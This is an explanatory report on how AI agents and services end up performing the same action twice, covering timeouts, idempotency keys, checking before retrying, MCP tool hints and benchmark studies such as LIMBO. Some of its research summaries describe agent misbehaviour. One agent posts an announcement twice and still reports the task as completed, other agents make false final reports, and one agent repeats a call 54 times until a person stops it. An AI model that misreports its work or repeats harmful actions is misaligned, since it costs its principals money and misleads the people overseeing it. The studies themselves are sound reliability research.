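# When Two Identical Agent Actions Are One Intended Act or Two

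## Why must a system decide whether a repeated action was meant?

Software that acts on requests, such as a shop's ordering system or a bank's payment service, sometimes receives the same request twice. The second may be the first request sent again by a person or program after a fault, or a new request from someone who wants the same thing again. Often nothing in the two requests shows which it is, but the system must still decide whether to act again. Network engineers have known about this problem for more than forty years. It can arise in new ways with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out.

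Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy a chair for $40. The manager is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. A language model only produces text, so it cannot contact a shop directly. Instead it writes a tool call, which names a function that an outside service offers, such as "place order", and gives the details of the order. The harness, the software around the model, sends the call to the shop and passes the reply back to the model. If no reply comes within a set time, such as thirty seconds, the harness stops waiting and reports a timeout. If the model then orders the chair again, the office may get one chair or two.

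### What a timeout leaves open

The timeout shows only that no reply arrived in time. The network may have lost the request on its way to the shop, in which case no order exists and ordering again is right. Or the shop may have taken the order, charged the card and sent a confirmation that the network lost. The server may also have crashed or just be slow, according to lecture slides from Princeton, and all of these cases may look the same to the client, the program that sent the request.

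Birrell and Nelson's *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984) describes this limit in a system they built at Xerox to let a program on one machine run a procedure on another. The system guaranteed that the procedure had run exactly once if the call returned, but if the call failed, the procedure had run either once or not at all, and "the user is not told which".

A request that seems lost may also just be slow and still arrive. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested AI agents on simulated services, deliberately losing, delaying or duplicating some messages. The same timeout message could follow any of three outcomes: the service never acted, it acted but its reply was lost, or the request was still under way and would take effect later. The agents could not tell whether the service had acted. In 136 pairs of trials that differed only in whether the timed-out request had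 taken effect, the agent's first move after the timeout was the same 87% of the time. Repeated runs of an identical trial agreed 82% of the time, so the hidden difference had no detectable effect on the agents' first move.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, write that the order either exists or does not, and that "unknown" describes what the caller knows about it. They contrast this with database transactions, where an outcome can also be in doubt for a while, but the participating machines run a recovery procedure that settles it. A shop that an agent calls over the internet runs no such procedure with the agent, so the outcome stays unknown until the shop offers some way to find out.

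### Three promises about how often something happens

Engineers classify systems by what they guarantee under this uncertainty. At-most-once means that an action takes effect once or not at all, and at-least-once means that it takes effect one or more times. The office manager wants exactly-once, which means that it takes effect one time only. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, describes the two weaker guarantees as relatively simple to provide. A client gets at-most-once by sending its request a single time, and at-least-once by resending it until a confirmation arrives. Exactly-once is harder, because a client that has received no confirmation must either stop and risk getting no chair or resend the order and risk getting two. This difficulty doesn't arise for idempotent actions, which have the same effect whether they are done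 once or repeatedly. Setting a delivery address is idempotent, but ordering a chair is not, because a second order can bring a second chair.

The recipe for at-most-once assumes that the network delivers each message no more than once, but the same guide warns that a message published once may arrive more than once. The receiver therefore has to help detect duplicates. In Birrell and Nelson's system, every call carried an identifier with a number that increased with each call, and the receiving machine could discard any call whose number was no higher than the last one from that caller.

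According to course slides from the University of Washington, the promises also differ in what a caller can infer from a report of success or failure. Under at-least-once, success means the action ran one or more times, and failure means it may have run, possibly several times. Under at-most-once, success means the action ran exactly once, and failure means it may have run once. An exactly-once system never reports failure, so it must keep trying until the action succeeds.

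All of these promises depend on counting actions, which requires deciding what counts as one action. An operation is something somebody intends to happen once, such as buying this chair, however many tries it takes. An attempt is one try at carrying out an operation, usually one tool call. An effect is a change that an attempt makes in the outside world, such as a charge on a card. Trofimov and Novikov use nearly the same vocabulary, and treat a retry as a second attempt at the same operation. In their example, a program pays an invoice, gets no acknowledgement and pays again, so one operation has two attempts and two effects. In these terms, exactly-once requires one effect per operation but allows any number of attempts.

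Philosophers draw a related distinction between an act type, which is a kind of act, and an act token, which is one performance of it at a particular time. Ordering a $40 chair from this shop is a type, and the order the agent placed at 10:02 on Tuesday is a token of it. A request that gives the product, price and address describes a type, so it doesn't establish whether a second token at 10:03 belongs to the same operation as the first.

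### Four ways to order the same chair twice

Suppose the shop receives two requests a minute apart, each for one chair at $40, and neither has a label. At least four histories could have led to them.

In case 1, the retry, the shop's first reply is lost and the agent calls again. In case 2, redelivery, the agent calls once and the network delivers the request twice. Li treats this as a separate fault because it produces no error. The agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to look further. In case 3, the second order, the manager wants two chairs, perhaps because a colleague asks for the same model a minute later, and the agent makes two identical calls on purpose. In case 4, the forgotten order, the agent buys the chair, loses its record of the purchase, finds "buy a chair" still on its list and decides again to order one. The manager wants one chair, so there is one operation,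 although the agent has decided on it twice.

| Case | Tool calls by the agent | What the shop receives | Chairs the principal wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retry | 2 | "One chair, $40", twice | 1 |
| 2. Redelivery | 1 | "One chair, $40", twice | 1 |
| 3. Second order | 2 | "One chair, $40", twice | 2 |
| 4. Forgotten order | 2 | "One chair, $40", twice | 1 |

The shop receives the same requests in every row, but the right number of chairs varies. A rule based only on what arrives must give the same answer for all four rows, so it will be wrong in at least one. Sending one chair fails the customer who wanted two, and sending two is right only for that customer. The time between the requests is some evidence, since software often retries within seconds, but people can also order a second chair within seconds, and a forgotten order may be repeated hours later.

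The information available to the agent also differs between the cases. An agent that retries after a timeout can see the earlier call and could, in principle, mark the new one as a repeat. An agent that has forgotten an earlier order has no record of it to refer to. In redelivery, the agent makes no second call to mark.

### Duplicates and wrongly suppressed actions

The shop can make two mistakes. It can produce a duplicate, which is an effect that occurs more often than its operation called for. It can also wrongly suppress an action, discarding a second action that somebody wanted because it looks like a repeat. The agent faces a similar choice before the shop sees a second request. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes how an agent that retries after a timeout risks a duplicate, while one that does not retry may leave its task unfinished.

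A system can guard against duplicates by comparing each request with recent ones and rejecting those that match. The payment processor Authorize.net does this. Its support page *Error 11 A duplicate transaction has been submitted* (2025) explains that the service reports an error when a transaction has the same amount and card information as another from the last few minutes. It compares several fields, including the merchant's login, card number, expiry date and transaction type. This stops many accidental double charges, but it can also stop a customer who buys a chair and, two minutes later, an identical one for a colleague. A longer time window catches slower retries but also blocks more genuine second orders, while a shorter one lets more of both through.

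*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measured this tradeoff on recorded runs of AI agents in simulated shopping and other applications. In these runs, an agent's code had failed partway and the agent had tried to recover. Trofimov and Novikov checked which of its later calls would have matched an earlier successful call by content. Of 30 recoveries that did harm, matching would have caught every harmful call in 14 to 18, depending on how strictly they compared the calls. It would also have matched calls that the task required in 30 episodes, 23 of which involved no harm. In one typical case, the shop rejects an order, the agent empties its cart, and it then has to add the same product again. The number of harmful recoveries caught is an upper bound because the matching was done after the runs had ended, and a live agent might have changed the details of a call once the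 system refused it.

A comparison that uses too little information can do even more damage. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) studied 147 incidents on a platform where agents write and repair software. One safeguard was meant to stop agents that kept making the same failed repair. It identified repeats by the name of the failing check, which stayed the same however many defects the agent had fixed. The safeguard therefore halted every such repair on its third round, including one that needed only a single missing entry to succeed. That run ended with three working components, down from six earlier. The researchers studied their own platform and make no claim about how common such failures are elsewhere, but in general, a comparison that takes less into account will mistake more wanted actions for repeats.

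### Where an agent's repeats come from

Long before agents, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) observed in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that a network can deliver a message twice, and that applications also create duplicates when they retry. Their example is a user who is puzzled when a computer doesn't respond and logs in again. The two logins are different messages to the network, so it cannot suppress the second one. Only the application can suppress it, if it has a way to recognise its own repeats.

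The same problem arises on the web. In 1997, while engineers were revising HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use, Koen Holtman objected to letting proxies, machines that relay requests, repeat them automatically. In a reply to the working group, Mogul (1997) quotes the objection that this would make the web "unsafe for ordering pizzas" and limits the passage on automatic repeats to the user's own client. *Retrying HTTP Requests* (Nottingham, 2016), a draft that has since expired, distinguishes repeats caused by the user, such as pressing a button twice, from those sent automatically by client software and from replays of the underlying network packets, which the nearest client may not be able to detect. Nottingham found that software followed the rules on automatic retries inconsistently, and concluded that applications must detect duplicates themselves if duplicates matter to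 them.

An agent adds more layers that can repeat an action. The tianpan.co blog post *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* lists four places where a repeat can start: the provider's client library, the code that wraps each tool, the runtime that manages the agent's steps, and the model.

The network client is the lowest layer that can repeat an action. Oracle's documentation for an older version of the programming language Java describes a setting, on by default, that makes the client automatically resend a failed POST request, the kind websites commonly use to submit orders. A bug report at OpenJDK, the open-source Java project, describes a program that makes one request and gets one error while the server receives two requests. If an agent using such a client gets the error and tries once more, the shop may receive four requests, although the model's history shows only two calls.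 Li simulated a client that silently retried up to three times, and the share of trials in which the agent got everything done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

Harnesses repeat calls when they recover from an interruption. Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, can resume an agent that stopped halfway. Its documentation page *Resume stopped agents* describes an agent that has finished with tools A and B and fails during C. On resuming, the framework restores the results of A and B and runs C again, even if C had already taken effect. The page warns that tools may run more than once and advises developers to add their own check where a repeat would do harm, such as for purchases.

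The model can repeat an action even when no message is lost. Some agents write short programs that make several calls in a row, and if the third call fails, the first two have already taken effect. In their study of recovery, Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 such failures in 13,988 recorded runs. In 70.6% of them, the agent rewrote the program and issued the earlier calls again. An agent can also repeat a call when nothing has failed. Shaikh and colleagues report an agent that successfully made the same call 54 times in eleven minutes before a person stopped the run.

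Agents have their own cause of forgetting, called compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks many harnesses replace the history with a shorter version. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a coding agent that had settled on a plan before compaction kept to it afterwards in 34% to 69% of runs, depending on the set-up. Losing the record of a purchase is a different failure, which the study does not test, but that record sits in the same history. A summary that leaves it out produces the forgotten order of case 4.

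None of these layers has full information about the others. A resend by the network client does not appear in the model's history, and the client treats a fresh call by the model as a new request, even if it repeats an earlier one. The shop has only the requests that reach it. An identifier that travels with the request through every layer, such as an idempotency key, can connect the repeats, as long as it is created where the call can still be matched to its operation.

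## What does an idempotency key do?

An idempotency key is a label, often a long random string, that a client attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. The service treats requests with the same key as attempts at one operation, and requests with different keys as separate operations, even if the requests are otherwise identical.

### How a service handles a labelled request

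Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a page of the payment company's documentation, describes a typical version. The client makes up a key and sends it with its request. If Stripe has no record of the key, it carries out the request and saves the reply. If it has a record, it checks that the details of the request are unchanged and sends the saved reply again, without charging anyone a second time. A shop that works this way would do roughly the following with each order:

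```
handle(customer, key, order):
    record = find(customer, key)

    if there is no record:
        save(customer, key, order, "in progress")
        reply = carry_out(order)
        save(customer, key, order, reply)
        return reply

    if record.order differs from order:
        return error "key already used for another order"

    if record.reply is "in progress":
        return error "still working, try again later"

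    return record.reply
```

Looking up the key and saving it as "in progress" must be one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of an order arrive together, the server could find no record for either, and the shop would send two chairs. Malcolm Featonby (2021), an engineer at AWS, writes in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* that saving the key and making the changes must also succeed or fail together. If the server saved the key and crashed before placing the order, it would reject every retry. If it placed the order and crashed before saving the key, a retry would buy a second chair.

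Even when a service uses idempotency keys, the outcome of a request can be unclear. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the result of a request that ends in a server error as unknown, because the request may still have had effects. Stripe's older programming interface, which still covers most of its services, saves that error and returns it to every retry with the same key, so the developer has to look up the payment to find out what happened. Stripe's *API v2 overview* describes a newer interface in which a retry with the same key reruns work that failed or partly failed, but makes no new changes if the first request succeeded.

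Now suppose the agent's software makes a new random key each time the agent decides to order, and reuses that key for any retry of the same order. The results in the four cases are as follows.

| Case | Keys the shop receives | Chairs the shop sends | Chairs the principal wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retry | A, A | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Redelivery | A, A | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Second order | A, B | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Forgotten order | A, B | 2 | 1 |

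In case 1, the second call gets the confirmation that the network lost. In case 2, the network copies the whole message, so both copies have the same key. In case 3, the agent decides twice and its software makes two keys, so the colleague gets a chair. Case 4 still goes wrong because the agent has no record of its first order and the software makes a second key, as in case 3. The shop receives keys A and B in both cases and cannot tell the two cases apart, because a key can only pass on what the calling software has recorded.

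### Why Amazon asks the caller for the label

A service could compute the label itself. Featonby considers using a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same input, so that any two identical requests from one customer count as one. This is reasonable for creating a database table, since two identical requests close together are probably one request sent twice. It fails for renting a server, because the customer may want two identical servers. AWS therefore prefers an identifier supplied by the caller, which Featonby says lets customers "clearly express intent through API semantics". The identifier also appears in AWS's logs and on the resulting server, so the customer can later check which request created it.

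The argument is convincing for customers who choose their own identifiers, but many customers don't choose them. In Featonby's demonstration, the command to start a server contains no identifier, so AWS's command-line tool generates one and reuses it for its automatic retries. If those retries all fail and the customer types the command again, the tool will generate a new identifier, and AWS will start a second server even if the first request succeeded. The two identifiers show that the command ran twice, but not whether the customer wanted one server or two.

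Featonby also considers it safest to assume that when a known identifier arrives with different details, the customer intended a different outcome, so AWS returns an error instead of repeating its old reply. Stripe has done the same since September 2015, according to its *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015). Before that, it returned an error only when a client reused a key for a different kind of request. An agent can trigger this error if the model rewrites part of the order, such as the delivery note, on its second try. Making a new key straight away would be risky, and Stripe advises developers to confirm first that the original operation did not succeed and is not still running.

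When a caller repeats a request exactly, AWS sends a reply with the same meaning as the first one, updated where necessary, for example to show that the server is now running. A service could also avoid a duplicate by returning an error saying that the server already exists. Featonby argues against this because the caller could not tell whether its own lost request or an earlier one had created the server. The caller would also have to handle an error that arose only because a reply went missing.

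### Random keys and computed keys

AWS's advice for AI agents is closer to the method that Featonby rejected. *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends hashing the request body together with the task type and the ID of the workflow, the larger job that the request belongs to. This produces the same key on every attempt. According to the guide, developers often generate a random key when they retry, and because it differs from the first attempt's key, the service carries out the request again.

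A random key can be just as stable if the program saves it. AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, a guide for programs that can resume after an interruption, recommends generating the key once, in a step whose result the system records, and passing that key to every attempt. If the program generates the key outside such a step, it gets a different key when it resumes.

The two methods differ in cases 3 and 4. Suppose the agent places two identical orders within one workflow. The computed keys match, so the shop sends one chair. That is right if the agent had forgotten the first order, but if the manager wanted two chairs, the shop has wrongly dropped the second order. With a new random key for each decision, the shop sends two chairs, which is right only if the manager wanted two. Including the workflow ID in the computed key helps if the colleague's request starts its own workflow, because the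 two orders then get different keys.

Computed keys also work only if the model writes the request the same way both times. If it writes "Main St." in the first order and "Main Street" in the second, the hashes differ and the shop sends two chairs.

Amazon SQS, a service that passes messages between programs, offers both kinds of label. AWS's *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS* explains that developers can have the service hash the body of each message or supply their own IDs. AWS's *Using the message deduplication ID in Amazon SQS* recommends supplying IDs when two messages have the same body but are meant to be separate, as in Featonby's example of the servers. It also recommends supplying them when a retry should count as the same message but has a different body because the sender included a retry counter.

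Stripe's documentation also suggests deriving the key from something that already exists, such as a shopping cart's ID. Submitting the same cart twice then produces the same key, even if the agent doesn't remember the first submission. This moves the problem to whoever creates the carts, who must make a separate one for each intended purchase.

### Where the protection ends

Services keep keys for very different lengths of time. Amazon SQS keeps them for five minutes. Its documentation gives the example of a car that loses its mobile connection before an acknowledgement arrives. If the car resends the message after more than five minutes, SQS accepts it as new. Stripe's older interface keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them. Reusing a deleted key starts a new operation. Stripe's newer interface recognises repeats for 30 days, and Amazon Pay stores keys indefinitely.

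Featonby considers it impractical to store identifiers indefinitely and warns that a new request might accidentally reuse an old one. For rented servers, AWS keeps the identifier for as long as the server exists, plus an interval for requests that arrive late.

These periods matter for an agent that stops to wait for a person's approval and resumes two days later. If a payment through Stripe's older interface is still unresolved after 24 hours, Stripe says not to retry it with either the old key or a new one. The developer should look up the payment and, if its outcome is still unclear, contact Stripe support before repeating the operation.

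A stored reply can also outlast the thing it describes. Featonby gives the example of a customer who starts a server and sends a retry that the network delays, while somebody else shuts the server down. When the retry arrives, AWS returns the original server's details, now marked as terminated, instead of starting a replacement. This prevents an old request from undoing a later decision, but a customer who wants a replacement must send a new identifier.

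Keys also have a limited scope. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* explains that AWS checks identifiers separately in each region and, for some requests, in each zone within a region. A customer who sends the same request with the same identifier to two regions gets a server in each. An agent that retries in a second region after a timeout in the first could therefore create a duplicate, even if it reuses the key. Likewise, if the agent buying the chair gives up on one shop and orders from another, no key connects the two orders.

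A retry may also arrive while the first request is still running. Stripe then reports a conflict, and the client should wait and try again with the same key. Stripe warns that a new key can start a second operation, so an agent that mistakes the conflict for a failure and retries with a new key could repeat the action.

The agent must include the key in its first attempt. If it sends the first order without a key and adds one to the retry, the shop finds no record of that key and sends another chair. Stripe's newer interface generates a key for any request that comes without one, but two such requests get different keys, so they can't be matched by key. Stripe's client libraries can generate keys for their own automatic retries. For retries that span separate calls or a restart of the program, Stripe tells developers to create a key for the operation, save it and supply it every time.

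### Actions that need no label

Idempotent actions are safe to repeat without a key, and AWS lists shutting down a server as one example. Actions that add to an existing amount are not, because each repeat adds more. If a shop has ten chairs in stock, setting the stock to 15 twice leaves 15, but adding five twice leaves 20. AWS's guide for resumable programs warns against increasing a counter without a check if a retry could apply the increase twice. It recommends storing each record under a fixed ID, so that a second write finds the existing record instead of creating another. The ID then works much like an idempotency key.

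An action's name does not always show whether it is safe to repeat. *Idempotent requests*, from Shopify, a company whose software runs online shops, explains that most requests to update or delete something need no key. A request that sets the items in a stock transfer does need one, because it may also do other work that is not safe to repeat.

Repeating a request to set a value is harmless only if nobody has changed that value in between. Suppose one employee sets the stock to 15, then another sells three chairs and sets it to 12. A late repeat of the first request would put it back to 15.

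### What tools declare to agents

An agent has to find out which of these protections a tool offers. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for listing and calling tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call includes the tool's name, its arguments, such as the product and address, and a request ID. It has no standard field for an idempotency key. The request ID cannot serve as one because it changes when the client resends a call. For example, if a server needs more information to finish a call, the client must repeat the call under a different ID.

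The revision of July 28, 2026 applies the same rule to broken connections. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says the client must issue the request again with a new ID if the connection breaks while a server is streaming its reply. The server must treat the break as a cancellation, but Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) says only that it "should" stop work as soon as practical. An order the server has already placed will stand, so a client that follows these rules can buy a second chair unless the tool has its own protection.

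Trofimov and Novikov's *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* calls this outcome, where one operation takes effect twice, a duplicated effect, and lists it first among eight anomalies. Trofimov and Novikov argue that excluding duplicated effects in general requires an interface that makes it possible to deduplicate by operation, for example with an operation ID.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers something weaker. A server can attach an annotation called idempotentHint to a tool. According to the documentation for MCP's software library, it indicates whether repeating a call with the same arguments has any additional effect. A client might use it to mark a call as "safe to retry on failure," according to a post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the server omits the annotation, the client should assume that repeating the call is not safe.

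Annotations are optional, and clients must not trust them unless they come from a trusted server. According to the blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use information it could not trust. MCP's developers settled on calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

As Trofimov and Novikov point out, the hint can mark a tool as safe to repeat but supplies no key. That is enough for a tool that sets a delivery address. The developer of a tool that orders chairs would have to mark it as not idempotent, which warns the agent about retries but gives it no safe way to retry. The developer could add a key as an ordinary argument. Repeating a call with the same key would then have no further effect, so the hint could accurately be positive, but the agent would have to learn from the tool's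 description which argument is the key and when to change it. A positive hint would also be accurate for a tool that permanently discards any order identical to an earlier one, so the agent could not tell the two tools apart from the hint alone. With the tool that discards repeats, the manager who wants two chairs would get only one.

To find out what tools declare in practice, Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on July 27, 2026. It listed 18,688 distinct servers, of which 9,234 could be contacted over the internet. The researchers asked each of these for its list of tools but did not call any. Just over half, 4,838 servers, returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. Nearly all the others failed to connect. For each tool, the researchers recorded idempotentHint and three other annotations, which cover whether the tool only reads data, can destroy data,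 and deals with outside parties.

Of all the tools, 74.0% had at least one of the four annotations and 61.7% had all four. Those shares fall to 52.8% and 30.3% without one publisher, which supplied 45.0% of the tools and gave every one all four annotations. The most common combination marked a tool as read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and in contact with outside parties. It covered 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% without that publisher. The idempotence hint adds little for a tool that only reads data.

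The census covers only servers that answered over the internet, and it measures what they declare, not how their tools behave. Some tools may accept keys or discard duplicates internally without declaring this in their annotations. An agent that relies only on the annotations cannot use that protection.

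## Can an agent avoid duplicates by checking first?

If a tool accepts no idempotency key, an agent whose order for a chair times out can check the shop's list of orders and order again only if the chair isn't on it. This method, called verify-before-retry, works if the first order already appears on the list or will never take effect. It fails if the order is still in transit to the shop when the agent checks.

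To measure how often agents succeed at this, Li built a test bed called LIMBO. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Twelve kinds of task combine these services, such as announcing a release on two platforms and emailing a summary to the team. In most episodes (single runs of one agent on one task), LIMBO makes one chosen call go wrong in one of twelve ways. Some of these faults are clear, such as a service-overloaded message, while others, such as a timeout or an interrupted batch, leave the outcome uncertain.

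The services also differ in their tool contracts, which are the guarantees they provide about their calls. Only billing and one social platform accept idempotency keys. Most services let the agent list the actions they have completed, but one social platform offers no list, and some lists lag. A sent email can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. The agent can also wait, or ask a simulated human operator, who looks up what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

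A hidden ledger records every effect. Li counts an extra effect as a duplicate even if the agent later undoes it, because a customer who gets a refund has still paid twice in the meantime. The study covers 25,930 episodes across nine models from five providers, with a minimal harness and three harnesses that developers use in practice. Almost all instructions ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once.

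### What a check can miss

Suppose the agent orders a chair at 10:02:00 and a queue delays the order by 90 seconds, the delay Li used in most of these tests. The agent checks the order list after the timeout, finds nothing and orders again. The last two columns show how many chairs the shop has on order, depending on whether the two requests carry the same key.

| Time | Event | Without a key | Same key on both |
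|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | The agent sends the first order | 0 | 0 |
| 10:02:30 | The harness reports a timeout | 0 | 0 |
| 10:02:35 | The agent checks the list, which is empty | 0 | 0 |
| 10:02:40 | The agent orders again and the shop confirms | 1 | 1 |
| 10:03:30 | The first order reaches the shop | 2 | 1 |

The list was accurate at 10:02:35, since the shop had no order. But the agent needed to know whether one would still arrive, and a list of past orders doesn't show that.

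Waiting a little before checking may not help. If the list lags by two minutes, the first order will not appear on it until 10:05:30. An agent that checks two minutes after the timeout, at 10:04:30, will find nothing and order again. Agents in LIMBO made this mistake because they counted the lag from the error, but it only starts when the late request takes effect. When a request was still under way, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending produced a duplicate, and 99% of them were relying on lagging lists.

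Li proves that no policy based on checking alone can avoid this problem in every case. Suppose an order to a service that accepts no keys times out. The network may have lost the order for good, or it may deliver the order later. If the agent's rule always gets the chair ordered within ten minutes when the first order is lost, the rule must make the agent order again. Now suppose the first order is only delayed, and takes longer than ten minutes plus the list's lag to arrive. Until the agent reorders, it sees the same things in both situations, so it reorders in both, and the shop ends up with two orders when the delayed one arrives.

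If the agent waits longer before checking, it takes a longer delay to cause a duplicate, but one is still possible. An agent that waits an hour can miss an order that arrives after two. The proof allows two exceptions. The agent can sometimes decline to finish the task, for example by reporting that it doesn't know whether the chair is on order. Or the service can promise a limit, for example that no request will take effect more than two minutes after the timeout. The agent can then wait until both that limit and the lag have passed, check once, and rely on the answer. Li notes that few services publish such a limit, and none of the simulated ones did.

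### Why resending with the same key works

Li's second proof concerns services that carry out at most one request per key and answer any repeat with the original outcome. The agent can then resend the order with the same key until it gets a confirmation. Every copy of the order carries that key, including the late one and any the network makes, so at most one can take effect. The agent stops only when the shop confirms the order, so at least one takes effect. For batches, the proof also assumes that the service resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped.

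The proof requires the service to remember the key for as long as a copy could still arrive. Amazon SQS, for example, does not guarantee this, because it remembers a key for only five minutes. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a key's expiry as part of the tool contract, and in its system an expired key does not justify a retry.

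Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, explains more generally why checks and keys behave differently. An agent cannot reliably choose a safe action when two situations look the same to it and no single action is safe in both. A tool can solve this by giving the agent evidence that distinguishes the situations, as a status check does. It can also make one action safe in both, as a key does, so the agent doesn't need to know which situation it is in. In Wang's experiments with three model families, tools with protections such as keys and conditional updates reduced duplicates by 56.9 percentage points. Tools for checking the result reduced false final reports by 27.8 percentage points, although this benefit varied a lot between models.

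### How often agents duplicated an action

LIMBO's results follow the same division. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate for six frontier (most capable) models and two weaker ones. Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the combined figures because it completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

| What the agent saw | What really happened | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
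| Timeout | The service acted and its reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error | The service acted anyway | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout | The request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | about 70% |
| Success | The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models nearly always handled a lost reply correctly because they checked before resending. They still retried when necessary. When the service had never acted, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and created a duplicate in 0.6%.

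Checking first was unreliable when the original request was still in progress. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, posted again, listed the posts once more and reported the task as completed. The original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, so the announcement appeared twice. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault on the same task and called the operator instead of posting again, so the announcement appeared once. Astra had the lowest duplicate rate for late requests, 25%, while the other frontier models ranged from 46% to 72%. Of the 84 late-request episodes in which agents never sent the request again, 99% ended with exactly one effect.

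When the network delivered a request twice, the stronger models had almost no advantage, because redelivery produces no error for them to investigate. Only a key on the original request could have prevented the second effect.

Other studies found less checking. Li describes Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), which introduced the method of comparing identical timeouts where the action either had or had not taken effect without the agent being told. In Sun's tests on software engineering tasks, five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) gave agents an ambiguous reply in 310 episodes and found that they checked before any repeat in 60. That measure is rough because it is based only on the names of certain tools and does not distinguish agents that retried blindly from those that accepted the reply and moved on.

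Instructions explain part of the variation. When Li removed the sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve. Most of the increase came from weaker models, which went from 29% to 51%, while frontier models went from 4% to 7%. For late requests, the rate rose from 58% to 71%. Duplicates also rose, from 22% to 34% in a matched set of episodes, when the tool descriptions omitted how far the lists lagged.

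Agents did not seem to take more care when an action was irreversible. After an ambiguous fault, they re-sent emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 6.3% for actions they could undo. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Letting the harness do the checking

If a model doesn't check reliably, the harness can check instead. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) put a layer of software between one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and its simulated tools. After an unclear reply, the layer checked whether the intended result already existed and resent the call only if it did not. It also attached idempotency keys.

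One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, the layer raised task success from 64% to 100% and reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20%. In the other task, recording an invoice, that share fell from 76% to 20%. Checking only that an invoice existed was not enough, because a fault could leave one with missing fields.

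These gains are probably larger than an ordinary agent would see. Mansoor and colleagues told the model in the comparison group to retry without checking and to leave out keys, whereas most of Li's frontier models already checked on their own. Each result also comes from only 25 runs. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried produced duplicates in about 20% of runs and completed about 80% of tasks. A version that checked and then retried produced duplicates in about 28% of runs and completed about 72% of tasks. Both did better than blind retries, which produced duplicates in 42% of runs and completed 58% of tasks, but retrying after the check had no clear benefit over checking alone.

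LIMBO also tested a protective layer that checks before any identical retry. It did little for frontier models because they were already checking. When GPT-6 Sol was told about the layer's check, it called the operator in 3% of episodes with late requests, instead of 12%. Its duplicates in these episodes rose from 50% to 71%, because the layer's check was no better than Sol's own at detecting a request still under way.

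### Does the model or the tool contract matter more?

Li estimated how much the choice of model, the tool contract and the type of fault each help predict whether an episode will contain a duplicate. Each factor's share is its average contribution across all the orders in which the factors can be added to the prediction. The shares below are therefore fractions of the variation that the three factors explain together.

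| Factor | Faults that a check can resolve | Faults that a check cannot resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

A better model helps a lot with the faults in the left column (lost replies, misleading server errors and half-finished batches). With the late requests and double deliveries in the right column, the result depends mostly on whether the service accepts a key or the action is idempotent.

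The exact shares depend on what Li compared. In a second experiment with only frontier models, the model's share for resolvable faults fell to 39%, because these models differed less. Li also decided to split the faults after planning the study. The planned analysis combined all these faults, and in it the contract accounted for 36% and the model for 9%. The harness made almost no difference. With the same models and faults, duplicate rates ranged from 26% to 30% across the four harnesses.

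Giving agents a list to check can even increase duplicates if the list misses late requests. Frontier models duplicated 28% of non-idempotent actions with an up-to-date list and 31% with a lagging one, but only 13% with no list. Without a list, they called the operator in 87% of these episodes. When they had one, they usually checked it and trusted the result.

This evidence is weaker than a direct experiment's, since only one platform lacked a list and its actions may have differed in other ways. It also depends on an operator who always answers truthfully, which many real agents don't have. When Li made the operator unresponsive in a separate set of episodes covering all the services, the duplicate rate was no higher (26%, compared with 28% when the operator answered), though some of the agents' questions would have remained unresolved.

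### What happens when every service accepts keys

Li tested the contract directly by running the same tasks with the option to attach a key to every non-idempotent action. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries.

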